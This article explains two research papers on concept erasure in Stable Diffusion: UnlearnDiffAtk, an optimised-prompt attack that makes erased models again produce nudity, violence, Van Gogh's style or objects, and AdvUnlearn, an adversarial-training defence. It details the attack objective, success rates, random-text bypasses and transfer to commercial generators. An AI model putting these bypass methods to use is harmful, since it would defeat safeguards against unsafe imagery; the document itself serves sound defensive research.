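# Jinghan Jia on the robustness of concept erasure in diffusion models

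## What is concept erasure, and what did Jia and colleagues ask about it?

Concept erasure, also called unlearning, means changing a trained image-generating model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity, one painter's style or one class of object. Jinghan Jia, a computer scientist whose doctoral research was at Michigan State University, coauthored two papers on whether erasure still works when someone deliberately alters the prompt. The first introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, a test that most of the erased models failed, and the second introduced AdvUnlearn, a training method meant to make erasure work against such prompts.

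### How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. Both papers use Stable Diffusion 1.4 by default, a model whose weights anyone can download. It denoises a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. Two of its parts matter for erasure. The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and the U-Net uses those numbers to predict the noise in the current latent. The software subtracts some of the predicted noise, feeds the result back into the U-Net, and repeats.

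To train such a model, developers take a captioned image, add random noise to it and have the U-Net guess what they added. The loss is the squared error between the true noise and the guess:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t|c)\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $x_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, and $\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t|c)$ is the prediction of a model with weights $\theta$. The average is over images, prompts, steps and draws of noise. The formula treats wanted and unwanted captions alike, so a model trained on material from the open internet learns nudity the same way it learns any other concept.

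The model can also make its prediction with an empty prompt. Subtracting that prediction from the one made with the prompt gives the direction in which the prompt pulls the image. Image software normally amplifies this difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely, which is called classifier-free guidance. The best-known erasure method does the reverse, using the difference to push the image away from the concept being erased.

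### Why developers erase concepts

The easy way to stop a model from producing nudity is to filter the prompt or the finished image. In *To Generate or Not?*, the paper that introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) object that users can easily disable such filters, and that a filter doesn't change what the model itself tends to generate. The first objection matters most for models with public weights, because whoever runs the model also controls the filter. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) raise a similar complaint in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, and extend it to methods that steer the model only during generation.

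Developers could instead clean the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining takes a great deal of computing, and Kumari and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note that a developer who receives removal requests from users would have to repeat it for every request. Cleaning is also imperfect. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered its training data to remove explicit material, but according to Zhang, Jia and colleagues the model can still generate harmful images.

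Erasure is the compromise, in which developers briefly train the finished model further, or fine-tune it, to remove one concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a simple example in which fine-tuning makes the model treat "Van Gogh" in a prompt as "Artist".

In machine learning, "unlearning" generally means removing the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Most concept erasure does a little less. It changes how the model responds to a concept's name, in the hope of removing the whole concept, but doesn't identify the training images that taught the model that concept.

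### ESD, the worked case

Both of Jia's papers use Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the 2023 method of Gandikota and colleagues, as their main comparison. ESD needs the name of the concept but no images. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, as a teacher and fine-tunes a second copy.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026), a later paper on erasure, lays out the steps. The model under training produces a partly noised latent. The frozen copy then makes two noise predictions for that latent, one with the concept $c_e$ as the prompt and one with an empty prompt, written $\emptyset$. ESD combines the two into a target:

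$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t|c_e)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|\emptyset)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|\emptyset)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the model's prediction when the concept's name is added. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of this change, while ESD subtracts $\eta$ times it. Suppose that at one point in the latent the frozen model predicts 2 with no prompt and 5 with "Van Gogh". The change is 3, so with $\eta=1$ the target is 2 − 3 = −1. With $\eta=0$ the target would be 2, and "Van Gogh" would act as an empty prompt. ESD therefore does more than make the model ignore the name, because it trains the model to shift its prediction in the opposite direction. The training loss is the squared distance between the fine-tuned model's prediction for $c_e$ and this target.

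The procedure is quick by the standards of the field. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024), which includes ESD as a baseline, runs it for 1,000 training iterations at $\eta=1$. ESD has two variants, which change different layers of the U-Net. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the U-Net, and suits erasing artists' styles, which users mostly ask for by name. ESD-u fine-tunes the other layers and suits erasing nudity, which can appear in an image whether or not the prompt mentions it.

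Gandikota and colleagues claimed that their method, ESD, removes a concept permanently, and that users cannot circumvent the removal even with access to the weights. The claim is right about users who would delete a filter, because an erased model has no separate component to delete. But the loss contains only one prompt, the concept's name. It has no term for other prompts that might lead to the same picture, and none that requires the network to lose the ability to draw it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues describe erasure methods in general as heuristic and approximate, and for that reason doubt that anyone should take their success on trust. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether ESD removes Van Gogh's style or only disconnects his name from it.

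### The other methods under test

Between them the two papers test eight more methods.

| Method | How it works | Tested in |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not (FMN) | Fine-tunes the U-Net to stop attending to the concept's words | Both papers |
| Ablating Concepts (AC) | Trains the model to give a stand-in "anchor" concept in place of the target | Both papers |
| Unified Concept Editing (UCE) | Rewrites weights with a formula, with no training run | Both papers |
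| Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) | Leaves the weights alone and steers away from the concept during generation | UnlearnDiffAtk |
| SalUn | Finds the weights that matter most to the concept and fine-tunes those | AdvUnlearn |
| ScissorHands (SH) | Also singles out the concept's most important weights before fine-tuning | AdvUnlearn |
| EraseDiff (ED) | Fine-tunes the model to denoise wrongly for the concept while protecting other content | AdvUnlearn |
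| Concept-SemiPermeable Membrane (SPM) | Inserts small add-on modules that suppress the concept | AdvUnlearn |

The teams tested each method only on the kinds of erasure its inventors had designed it for. UCE's inventors had also applied it to harmful content, but Zhang, Jia and colleagues could not reproduce those results, so they tested it only on painting style. The AdvUnlearn paper, however, includes UCE in its nudity comparison.

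### The two questions, and Jia's part in them

The UnlearnDiffAtk paper asks how to measure whether an erased model is robust enough to trust. Its approach comes from older work on image classifiers, where researchers judge a system by its worst case rather than its average one. They search for small changes to the input that make the system fail. For erasure, this search produces an adversarial prompt, which is a prompt altered by optimisation so that an erased model produces the erased concept. The test is white-box, meaning the tester can read the model's weights. This standard is demanding but reasonable for ESD, given the claim its inventors made about users with access to the weights.

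In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) follow up by asking whether developers can make erased models more robust to such prompts with a reasonable amount of computation and without ruining the models for everything else. Their method, AdvUnlearn, applies adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it during training.

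Both papers come from Sijia Liu's OPTML group at Michigan State, where Jia began a doctorate under Liu in August 2021. Jia and Yimeng Zhang are equal first authors, among eight, on the UnlearnDiffAtk paper, which appeared at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2024. Liu's 2026 CV lists the paper as one of five representative publications on trustworthy machine learning. Zhang is first author and Jia third of nine on AdvUnlearn, published the same year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Jia was also fourth of seven authors on UnlearnCanvas, a dataset of stylised images for benchmarking unlearning in diffusion models. Jia's CV lists it in the NeurIPS 2024 datasets and benchmarks track.

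Both papers fit the interests Jia lists on a personal homepage. These include machine unlearning, as a way to align generative models with human ethical standards and remove selected data from them, and resistance to jailbreaking. Jailbreaking means wording an input to get around a model's safeguards. The first paper presents a way to jailbreak unlearned models, and the second presents a defense intended to prevent this.

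Jia's later work leans towards language models. For example, *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2026) compares ways of training models that reason at length to reason safely. In November 2025, the OPTML Group announced that the Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research had selected Jia. In April 2026, Jia took first place in the Fitch H. Beach Award, which the Michigan State University College of Engineering describes as its most prestigious research competition (*College recognizes excellence in doctoral research, graduate achievement and research communication*). The college still listed Liu as Jia's advisor.

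### The test prompts and the four measures

The prompts cover harmful content, artistic style and objects. For harmful content, both papers use I2P, a public collection of "inappropriate image prompts" that lead ordinary diffusion models to produce unsafe pictures. The UnlearnDiffAtk paper uses 142 of them for nudity, 756 for violence and 727 for illegal activity, while AdvUnlearn uses only nudity prompts for this category. For style, both papers use 50 prompts for paintings in the style of Van Gogh, following the ESD paper's set-up. For objects, the teams had the language model GPT-4 write 50 prompts for each class in Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, and checked that the original Stable Diffusion could draw what the prompts described. The tested classes are church, parachute, garbage truck and tench, a freshwater fish.

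In the UnlearnDiffAtk experiments, each prompt keeps its original random seed and guidance scale. Both settings affect the picture, so with them fixed, any change in the result comes from the wording.

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts for which the erased concept appears in the image. A lower ASR means more robust erasure. The no-attack rate is the same share with the original, unaltered prompts. Zhang, Jia and colleagues include prompts that already worked without an attack in the ASR, so the attack's own contribution is the difference between the two rates. That difference can be much smaller than the ASR. For example, UCE still produces recognisable Van Goghs for 62% of the unaltered prompts. With only 50 prompts, one image changes the rate by two percentage points, so differences of that size between methods mean little.

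The team used software to check whether the concept appeared in each image. A detector called NudeNet looks for nudity, a classifier called Q16 looks for other harmful content, and an ImageNet classifier identifies objects. For style, the team trained a classifier to tell 129 painting styles apart. They found it too strict to count an image only when Van Gogh was the classifier's top prediction, so they also report a "Top-3" rate, which counts an image if Van Gogh is among the three most likely styles. This standard is loose, since an image that only resembles a similar painter's work could meet it. In every task, the classifier's mistakes affect the ASR.

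A low ASR is easy to achieve, because a model that produced static for every prompt would score zero. The AdvUnlearn paper therefore adds two measures of what the model can still do, both computed on 10,000 images generated from 10,000 everyday captions in the COCO dataset. FID measures the distance between the generated images as a set and a set of real ones, and lower means better image quality. A model could still do well on FID with good-looking images that don't match their prompts. The CLIP score measures how well each image matches its prompt, and higher is better. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 16.70 and a CLIP score of 0.311, and an erased model should stay as close to those figures as possible.

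## How does UnlearnDiffAtk test an erased model, and what did it find?

UnlearnDiffAtk searches for a few words that, placed in front of an ordinary prompt, make an erased model draw the concept its developers tried to remove. The tester starts with a prompt that makes the original model draw the concept and a target image of it. The search then varies the added text, which must consist of tokens (words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary), to bring the erased model closer to producing that image. Because the test is white-box, the tester can use the model's weights to calculate how changing the text would alter the model's predictions.

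Zhang and colleagues use the erased model itself to score each candidate in the search, relying on an earlier discovery that diffusion models can classify images as well as generate them. Generating a finished picture for each candidate and passing it to an image classifier would also work, but this is slow and requires a suitable classifier.

### A diffusion model as a classifier

In *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023), Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues classify a photograph by adding noise to it and having the model predict that noise once for each candidate caption. The caption with the smallest error becomes the label. For example, given a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, they compare the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed", a similar white dog. The method needs no further training. With a diffusion model trained on the ImageNet classes, it labelled 79.1%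 of ImageNet test images correctly.

The justification is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an image given a caption into the probability of a caption given an image:

$$p_\theta(c_i|x)=\frac{p(c_i)\,p_\theta(x|c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p_\theta(x|c_j)}$$

If every caption is equally likely beforehand, the $p(c)$ terms cancel. The exact value of $p_\theta(x|c)$ is out of reach for a diffusion model, so Li and colleagues approximate its logarithm by the negative of the average noise error. Write that error as $L(c)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t|c)\|_2^2\right]$. Then

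$$p_\theta(c_i|x)\approx\frac{e^{-L(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-L(c_j)}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{L(c_i)-L(c_j)}}$$

The right-hand form contains only differences between errors. If two captions have errors of 1.0 and 1.5, the caption with the lower error gets a probability of about 62%, and errors of 10.0 and 10.5 give the same result. This helps in practice because Li and colleagues found that a single caption's error varies greatly with the noise drawn. The difference between two captions' errors is much steadier when both are measured with the same noise.

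### From the classifier to the attack

Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of the erased model, $x_{tgt}$ the target image and $c'$ the altered prompt. The attack looks for the $c'$ to which the erased model, used as a classifier, gives the highest probability as a label for the target image. By the formula above, that means making the denominator as small as possible:

$$\min_{c'}\;\sum_j e^{L(c')-L(c_j)}$$

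In this form the tester would have to compute errors for a whole list of alternative prompts $c_j$, and nothing in the problem determines which prompts belong on the list. Zhang and colleagues get rid of the list with Jensen's inequality. For a convex function such as the exponential, the value at the midpoint of two numbers is at most the average of the values at those numbers. Since $L(c')-L(c_j)$ is the midpoint of $2L(c')$ and $-2L(c_j)$,

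$$e^{L(c')-L(c_j)}\;\le\;\tfrac12 e^{2L(c')}+\tfrac12 e^{-2L(c_j)}$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c'$, so the search can ignore it. The exponential rises with its argument, so the search can ignore that too, which leaves the final objective:

$$\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_{tgt,t}|c')\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_{tgt,t}$ is the target image with noise added to the level of step $t$. This is the ordinary loss used to train a diffusion model's weights to denoise captioned images, but the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the caption until the erased model can denoise an image of the erased concept.

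Minimising an upper bound doesn't in general minimise the quantity it bounds. Zhang and colleagues argue that their bound is tight if there are only two labels, such as "Van Gogh" and "not Van Gogh". The sum is then $1+e^{L(c')-L(c_2)}$, where $c_2$ is the fixed alternative, so whatever minimises $L(c')$ also minimises the sum. "Tight" here means that minimising the bound and minimising the sum have the same solution. The two sides of the Jensen inequality are equal only when both errors are zero.

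The argument is stronger than the paper presents it, and the Jensen step is unnecessary. Because $e^{L(c')-L(c_j)}$ equals $e^{L(c')}$ times $e^{-L(c_j)}$, the sum over any fixed list of alternatives is 1 plus a constant multiple of $e^{L(c')}$. The same prompt therefore minimises the sum however long the list is.

A prompt with a low error on one noised image won't necessarily produce the concept when the model starts from pure noise, so the team checked by generating images and running the detectors on them.

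In the main experiments, the target image came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The tester can prepare it in advance, so the search doesn't require a second model. The source of the image doesn't seem to matter much. With target images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the success rate against ESD fell from 76.05% to 73.94% for nudity and stayed at 60% for churches. The team also used pictures from the internet, which had to show the erased concept but didn't have to match the prompt.

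### P4D, the two-model alternative

While Zhang and colleagues were preparing their paper, Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, published a similar attack called P4D. It keeps the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, as a guide:

$$\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t|c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t|c')\|_2^2\right]$$

P4D uses the original model to predict the noise in a latent $z_t$ given the inappropriate prompt $c$, then searches for a prompt $c'$ that makes the erased model predict the same noise. UnlearnDiffAtk instead compares the erased model's prediction with the true noise, which is known because the tester added it.

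UnlearnDiffAtk takes about a quarter less time than P4D because it drops the second model. On one graphics card, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 26.29 minutes per prompt for harmful content, against 34.70 for P4D. The averages were 38.87 and 50.79 minutes for painting style, and 31.32 and 43.65 for objects.

The two teams got conflicting results on whether an attack using one model works as well as an attack using two. Chin and colleagues included a one-model baseline whose objective is close to that of UnlearnDiffAtk. Against ESD, it succeeded on 26.59% of nudity prompts, while the two variants of P4D reached 50.65% and 47.19%. They concluded that information from both models makes the search more effective. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the one-model attack did slightly better. The teams used different prompts and search procedures, so the ranking may reflect how each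 team ran the search more than which objective is better.

### Results

The table gives results from the paper's 2024 conference version, as percentages of the test prompts. The Van Gogh results use the strict "top-1" standard, which requires the style classifier to rank Van Gogh first. The erased models were made with methods available in 2023 and early 2024.

| Erased concept | Method | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
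|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity (142 prompts) | ESD | 20.42 | 69.71 | 76.05 |
| | SLD | 33.10 | 77.46 | 82.39 |
| | FMN | 88.03 | 97.89 | 97.89 |
| Violence (756) | ESD | 27.12 | 80.56 | 80.82 |
| | SLD | 22.93 | 62.43 | 62.57 |
| | FMN | 43.39 | 85.85 | 84.13 |
| Illegal activity (727) | ESD | 30.99 | 85.83 | 85.01 |
| | SLD | 27.78 | 81.98 | 82.81 |
| | FMN | 32.83 | 88.03 | 86.66 |
| Van Gogh, top-1 (50) | ESD | 2 | 30 | 32 |
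| | FMN | 10 | 54 | 56 |
| | AC | 12 | 68 | 77 |
| | UCE | 62 | 98 | 94 |
| Church (50) | ESD | 14 | 56 | 60 |
| | FMN | 52 | 98 | 96 |
| Parachute (50) | ESD | 4 | 48 | 54 |
| | FMN | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| Tench (50) | ESD | 2 | 28 | 36 |
| | FMN | 42 | 96 | 100 |
| Garbage truck (50) | ESD | 2 | 20 | 24 |
| | FMN | 40 | 98 | 98 |

ESD failed on 29 of the 142 nudity prompts before the attack and on 108 under it. Forget-Me-Not (FMN) produced nudity for 125 of the unaltered prompts, so its erasure had already largely failed, and the 97.89% attack success rate against it is little evidence of the attack's strength. UCE's erasure of Van Gogh is a similar case.

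ESD held up best on garbage trucks. Under attack, it generated no recognisable truck for 38 of the 50 prompts, whereas FMN failed on almost every object prompt. ESD's Van Gogh result depends heavily on the standard used. Under the looser top-3 standard, the attack raised the success rate from 16% to 76%.

UnlearnDiffAtk beats P4D more consistently on speed than on success rate. It has the higher success rate in 13 of the 21 rows and P4D in five, with three ties. P4D did better against FMN on violence, illegal activity and churches, against ESD on illegal activity, and against UCE on Van Gogh. P4D also led by two points on the top-3 measure for ESD and AC. Most of the gaps are small, whichever attack leads. On harmful content, UnlearnDiffAtk's clearest lead is against ESD on nudity, where it succeeded on nine more prompts than P4D.

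A low rate in the table doesn't prove that an erasure is robust, since a better search might find more failures. In tests of SLD, which steers the model during generation, Chin and colleagues switched off the steering while they searched for prompts and switched it back on to test them. One variant of P4D then succeeded on 40.98% of nudity prompts, up from 25.67%, although the other barely improved. They concluded that the steering had partly obstructed the search and given a false sense of safety. The same effect could partly explain SLD's relatively low rate of 62.57% on violence.

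### How much did optimisation add?

Zhang and colleagues also ran a control that added random text to the nudity prompts, with as many tries per prompt as the attack had optimisation steps. ESD failed on 82 of the 142 prompts (57.75%).

ESD already failed on 29 prompts with no attack, which left 113. If the random-text total includes those 29, as the attack's total does, random text got past ESD on 53 more prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk did so on 79 more. So random text achieved about two-thirds of the attack's gain without any optimisation, and the search itself added 26 prompts, or 18 percentage points. That contribution is real, but much smaller than the rise from 20.42% to 76.05% suggests.

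For ESD, the control result is arguably more worrying than the attack result, because it means that a user without access to the weights could get past the erasure on most of these prompts by adding arbitrary words and trying repeatedly. The repetition is important, though. Chin and colleagues ran their own random controls, only on prompts that ESD had blocked, and found much lower rates. Scattering random tokens through the prompt succeeded 14.13% of the time, and shuffling the words 11.36%. Replacing the whole prompt with random tokens succeeded only 0.95% of the time, since the prompt then no longer refers to the concept. They describe generating three images per prompt but don't mention repeatedly redrawing the random text, which probably explains much of the difference from the 57.75%. P4D kept the best of many intermediate prompts, so part of its lead over those controls may come from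 having more chances.

A second control changed the random seed, which sets the initial noise, and kept the prompt fixed. Its reported success rate is 14.01%, lower than with no attack, but Zhang and colleagues calculated it differently. They computed the share of tries that succeeded for each prompt, then averaged those shares. The 57.75% for random text equals 82 of 142 prompts, which is consistent with counting every prompt that had at least one success. No whole number of prompts gives 14.01%. If one seed in seven succeeded for every prompt, averaging would give about 14%, while counting prompts with at least one success in dozens of tries would give close to 100%. The 14.01% is therefore not evidence that new seeds are less dangerous than new words.

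Other experiments suggest that ESD's weakness doesn't depend on a finely tuned attack. When the team varied the length of the added text, the success rate stayed between 71.13% and 76.05%. The headline figure is the highest in that range, so it slightly overstates the attack's typical success. The prompts can also work on models other than the one used to find them, so someone using them may not need the white-box access that the search requires. Prompts that P4D found against ESD succeeded 94.90% of the time on the same SLD version that Zhang and colleagues tested. Chin and colleagues also tried prompts that had worked on all four of their open models on commercial image generators. They worked 30.70% of the time on Midjourney and 8.77% on DALL·E 3.

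### Where the text and the tables disagree

Several statements in the paper don't match its own numbers, and they remain in the conference version. Zhang and colleagues write that top-3 success against ESD on Van Gogh exceeds 80%, but the main table gives 76%. The only top-3 result for ESD above 80% is 82%, obtained with target images from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

They also write that, before the attacks, they confirmed that the erased models were "unable to generate images corresponding to an inappropriate prompt". The no-attack rates, which range from 2% for ESD on Van Gogh to 88.03% for FMN on nudity, contradict this. This matters because the statement encourages readers to credit every success to the attack. A related sentence treats a higher no-attack rate as a sign of robustness, when it indicates less robustness.

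Zhang and colleagues make two comparisons that are too sweeping. They say UnlearnDiffAtk "consistently" beats P4D on objects, but it lost to P4D on churches with FMN and tied on parachutes and garbage trucks. They also call ESD more robust than SLD on harmful content, which is true for nudity but not for violence or illegal activity.

The remaining problems are numerical. If each of the 50 prompts counts once, every rate must be an even number, so the 77% for AC on Van Gogh can't be right. The stated 23.5% time saving on harmful content should be 24.2%; 23.5% fits the timings for painting style. Some SLD results also differ between versions of the paper. In a preprint, Zhang and colleagues reported that the attack raised SLD's failure rate on illegal activity from 7.85% to 48.28%, but the conference version reports a rise from 27.78% to 82.81%. The SLD figures for illegal activity are therefore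 less trustworthy than the ESD ones, which are the same in both versions.

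## How does AdvUnlearn make erasure more robust, and at what cost?

During training, AdvUnlearn runs the kind of search that UnlearnDiffAtk runs on a finished model. At each step it searches for an altered prompt that brings the erased concept back, then adjusts the model so that this prompt stops working. The resulting models resist attack far better than ESD's. But training takes about a day per concept, and the model with nudity erased follows ordinary prompts less closely than the original does.

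### Adversarial training

The idea comes from image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $L$ the classifier's loss. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes an attacker may make, such as shifting every pixel by a tiny amount. The inner problem finds the most damaging change for the current weights, and the outer problem trains the weights on the changed image. If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no attack within $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the classifier. This guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside $\mathcal{S}$, and training often falls well short of achieving it even within $\mathcal{S}$. On CIFAR10,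 a standard set of small photographs, their classifier was right only 46% of the time under their strongest attacks.

In this formula the attacker maximises exactly what the defender minimises. Zhang and colleagues loosen that and give each side its own loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\ell_{u}(\theta,c^{*})\quad\text{subject to}\quad c^{*}=\arg\min_{c'}\;\ell_{atk}(\theta,c')$$

The altered prompt $c'$ has to stay close to the name of the erased concept. The attack loss $\ell_{atk}$ is the one P4D uses, and a low value means that the altered prompt makes the erased model behave as if nobody had erased anything. The defender's loss has two parts:

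$$\ell_{u}(\theta,c^{*})=\ell_{ESD}(\theta,c^{*})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\|\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t|\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|\tilde c)\|_2^2\right]$$

The first part is the ESD loss with the adversarial prompt in place of the concept's name. The second part, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises the model when its predictions on harmless prompts $\tilde c$ from a retain set differ from the original model's.

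Receler, an earlier erasure method than AdvUnlearn, also trains against adversarial prompts, using small modules inserted into the U-Net. As *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) explains, Receler protects other content by confining the erasure to the parts of the image that attend to the concept, whereas AdvUnlearn relies on the retain set.

### One training iteration

Each iteration starts with a random vector of the kind that normally represents a token. The software puts this vector before the concept's name and, with the model's weights fixed, adjusts the vector in 30 small gradient steps to lower the attack loss.

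AdvUnlearn then holds the finished prefix fixed and computes the ESD loss for the prefixed prompt. It also draws five retain prompts, measures how far the model has drifted from the original on them, and adds that drift, multiplied by $\gamma$ (0.3 for nudity, 0.5 for styles and objects), to the loss. One optimiser step changes the weights to lower the total. The next iteration starts from a new random vector, so the attack always targets the current model. A full run has 1,000 iterations.

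The training attack is less constrained than UnlearnDiffAtk, the team's main test, because its vector doesn't have to correspond to any real word. Zhang and colleagues call UnlearnDiffAtk an "unseen" attack because its loss differs from the one used in training. This difference in loss seems to matter little. Against the finished nudity-erasure model, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 30 of 142 prompts, and P4D, which uses the training loss, succeeded on 28.

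### Reaching the final design

The team arrived at AdvUnlearn in stages, using nudity as the test case. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 16.70.

| Method | Part trained | Retain set | ASR (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | U-Net | No | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | U-Net | No | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | Yes | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | No | 3.52 | 59.10 |
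| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Yes | 21.13 | 19.34 |

Adding only adversarial training to ESD cut the attack success rate by 30 percentage points (the paper's text says approximately 20%) but damaged the images, including those for harmless prompts such as a dog on the ground. Zhang and colleagues say the damage probably occurs because the ESD loss contains nothing to protect other content, so training against attacks affects everything the model generates.

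The retain set restored most of the image quality but removed most of the robustness gain. The model still failed on 92 prompts (64.79%), only 12 fewer than plain ESD. On the U-Net, the team therefore had to give up much of either robustness or image quality.

Training the text encoder instead, with the same loss and a retain set, lowered the ASR to 21.13% and gave a slightly better FID than the U-Net version. The encoder is much smaller, with 123 million parameters against the U-Net's 860 million, and every prompt has to pass through it. The team also cites earlier work which found that the components controlling what a diffusion model draws are concentrated in the text encoder.

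ESD applied to the text encoder let through only five of 142 prompts, but the model lost much of its general ability to generate images (FID 59.10).

The team doesn't report results for ESD on the text encoder with a retain set but without adversarial training. That run might have done well, since plain ESD on the text encoder already has an ASR of 3.52%. Without it, there is no way to tell how much of AdvUnlearn's final robustness comes from the attacks used in training and how much from choosing to train the text encoder. Cutting the attack from 30 steps to one raised the ASR from 21.13% to 28.87%, which is some indirect evidence that the attacks help.

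Erasing nudity required training the whole encoder. When the team trained only the first layer, the ASR was 72.54%, about the same as ESD's. It fell to 33.80% with five layers and 21.13% with all twelve. Training the first layer was enough for styles and objects, which fits the idea that nudity is harder to erase because so many prompts can generate it.

### The retain set

The retain set has 243 prompts, each of the form "a photo of" followed by an everyday object. The object names come from an existing image dataset, and a large language model removes any that might work against the erasure. If the erased concept is an object such as a church, the model removes prompts that name it or a synonym. For nudity, it also removes prompts that stress attractive clothing or particular body parts.

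| Source of object names | Filtered | ASR (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No | 51.41 | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 45.07 | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | No | 38.03 | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | Yes | 21.13 | 19.34 | 0.290 |

The four prompt sets are the same size, yet the worst choice more than doubles the attack's success. Filtering the COCO names accounts for a difference of 24 of the 142 test prompts. A prompt close to nudity trains the model to keep its original behavior in the same region where the other half of the loss is meant to change it. The filter probably has a downside too, because nothing in the loss protects harmless images close to the boundary, such as swimwear. FID and CLIP scores averaged over everyday captions would barely reflect any damage to those images.

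The CLIP score and the ASR fall together in this table and in the team's other experiments. Raising the retain weight $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 and the ASR from 13.18% to 36.63%. The published setting of 0.3 is a compromise, and a developer who cared more about how well the model follows prompts could reasonably pick a higher one.

This trade-off makes some of the design choices look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues report that putting the adversarial vector in front of the concept's name works best, with an ASR of 21.13%, compared with 36.63% for replacing the name and 45.07% for adding the vector to the name's own. But replacement had a higher CLIP score, 0.298 against 0.290. With $\gamma$ at 0.7, the prefix gives the same 36.63% ASR and a CLIP score of 0.300, so most of its apparent advantage over replacement comes from a different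 balance between ASR and CLIP score. The filter does improve results by this test. The unfiltered COCO set gave an ASR of 38.03% at a CLIP score of 0.293, while the filtered set with $\gamma$ at 0.5 gave 27.46% at almost the same score.

The headline result of 21.13% also appears in the sweep over the weight $\gamma$. This suggests that the team chose $\gamma$ using the same prompts on which it reported the result, which would make the result look somewhat better than it should.

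### Results against other methods

The table compares AdvUnlearn with ESD and, where another method came close on robustness, with that method.

| Erased concept | Method | ASR (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 73.24 | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| | SalUn | 11.27 | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 21.13 | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| Van Gogh | ESD | 36 | 18.71 | 0.304 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 2 | 16.96 | 0.308 |
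| Church | ESD | 60 | 20.95 | 0.300 |
| | ScissorHands | 6 | 68.02 | 0.277 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 6 | 18.06 | 0.305 |
| Parachute | ESD | 58 | 21.40 | 0.299 |
| | ScissorHands | 24 | 55.18 | 0.282 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 14 | 17.78 | 0.306 |
| Tench | ESD | 48 | 18.12 | 0.301 |
| | ScissorHands | 8 | 57.66 | 0.280 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 4 | 17.26 | 0.307 |
| Garbage truck | ESD | 26 | 24.81 | 0.290 |
| | ScissorHands | 2 | 67.76 | 0.283 |
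| | AdvUnlearn | 8 | 17.92 | 0.305 |

AdvUnlearn's advantage is clearest for style and objects, where it beats ESD on all three measures in every case. Its worst result there is on parachutes, with seven failures in 50. ScissorHands matches it on churches and beats it on garbage trucks, but with an FID above 65. The sample images also suggest that AdvUnlearn removes concepts fairly cleanly. The model drew a parking lot when prompted for a garbage truck in a parking lot, and a baby in a pond, without the fish, when prompted for a baby tench in a pond.

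AdvUnlearn's 2% for Van Gogh, one painting in 50, was probably measured under the strict top-1 rule, so some of the other 49 paintings may still have looked a good deal like Van Gogh's. The evidence is ESD's 36%, which is close to its 32% under the top-1 rule in the UnlearnDiffAtk paper and far from its 76% under the looser top-3 rule.

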